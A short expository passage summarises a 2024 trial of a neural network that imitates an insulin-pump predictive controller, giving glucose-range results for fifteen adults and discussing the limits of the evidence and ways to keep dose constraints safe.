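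In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate a model predictive controller for insulin pumps. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order.

| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86% | 87% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |

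Given identical inputs, the two controllers recommended doses that differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour, and the network needed about a sixth as much computation. Neither controller caused a serious adverse event. The difference in time below 70 mg/dL was about two minutes in a 20-hour session.

This is good evidence that the network reproduced its expert in ordinary use, including the expert's caution. Fifteen people observed over 20 hours are too few to measure rare, severe lows, and a small average difference in dose doesn't rule out a large one in an unusual state. Schoellig and colleagues note that a network approximating a predictive controller can still satisfy its constraints if the designer leaves a margin for the approximation error or projects each output onto the allowed set. For an insulin pump, the projection could cap the dose based on current glucose and the insulin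 still active in the body.
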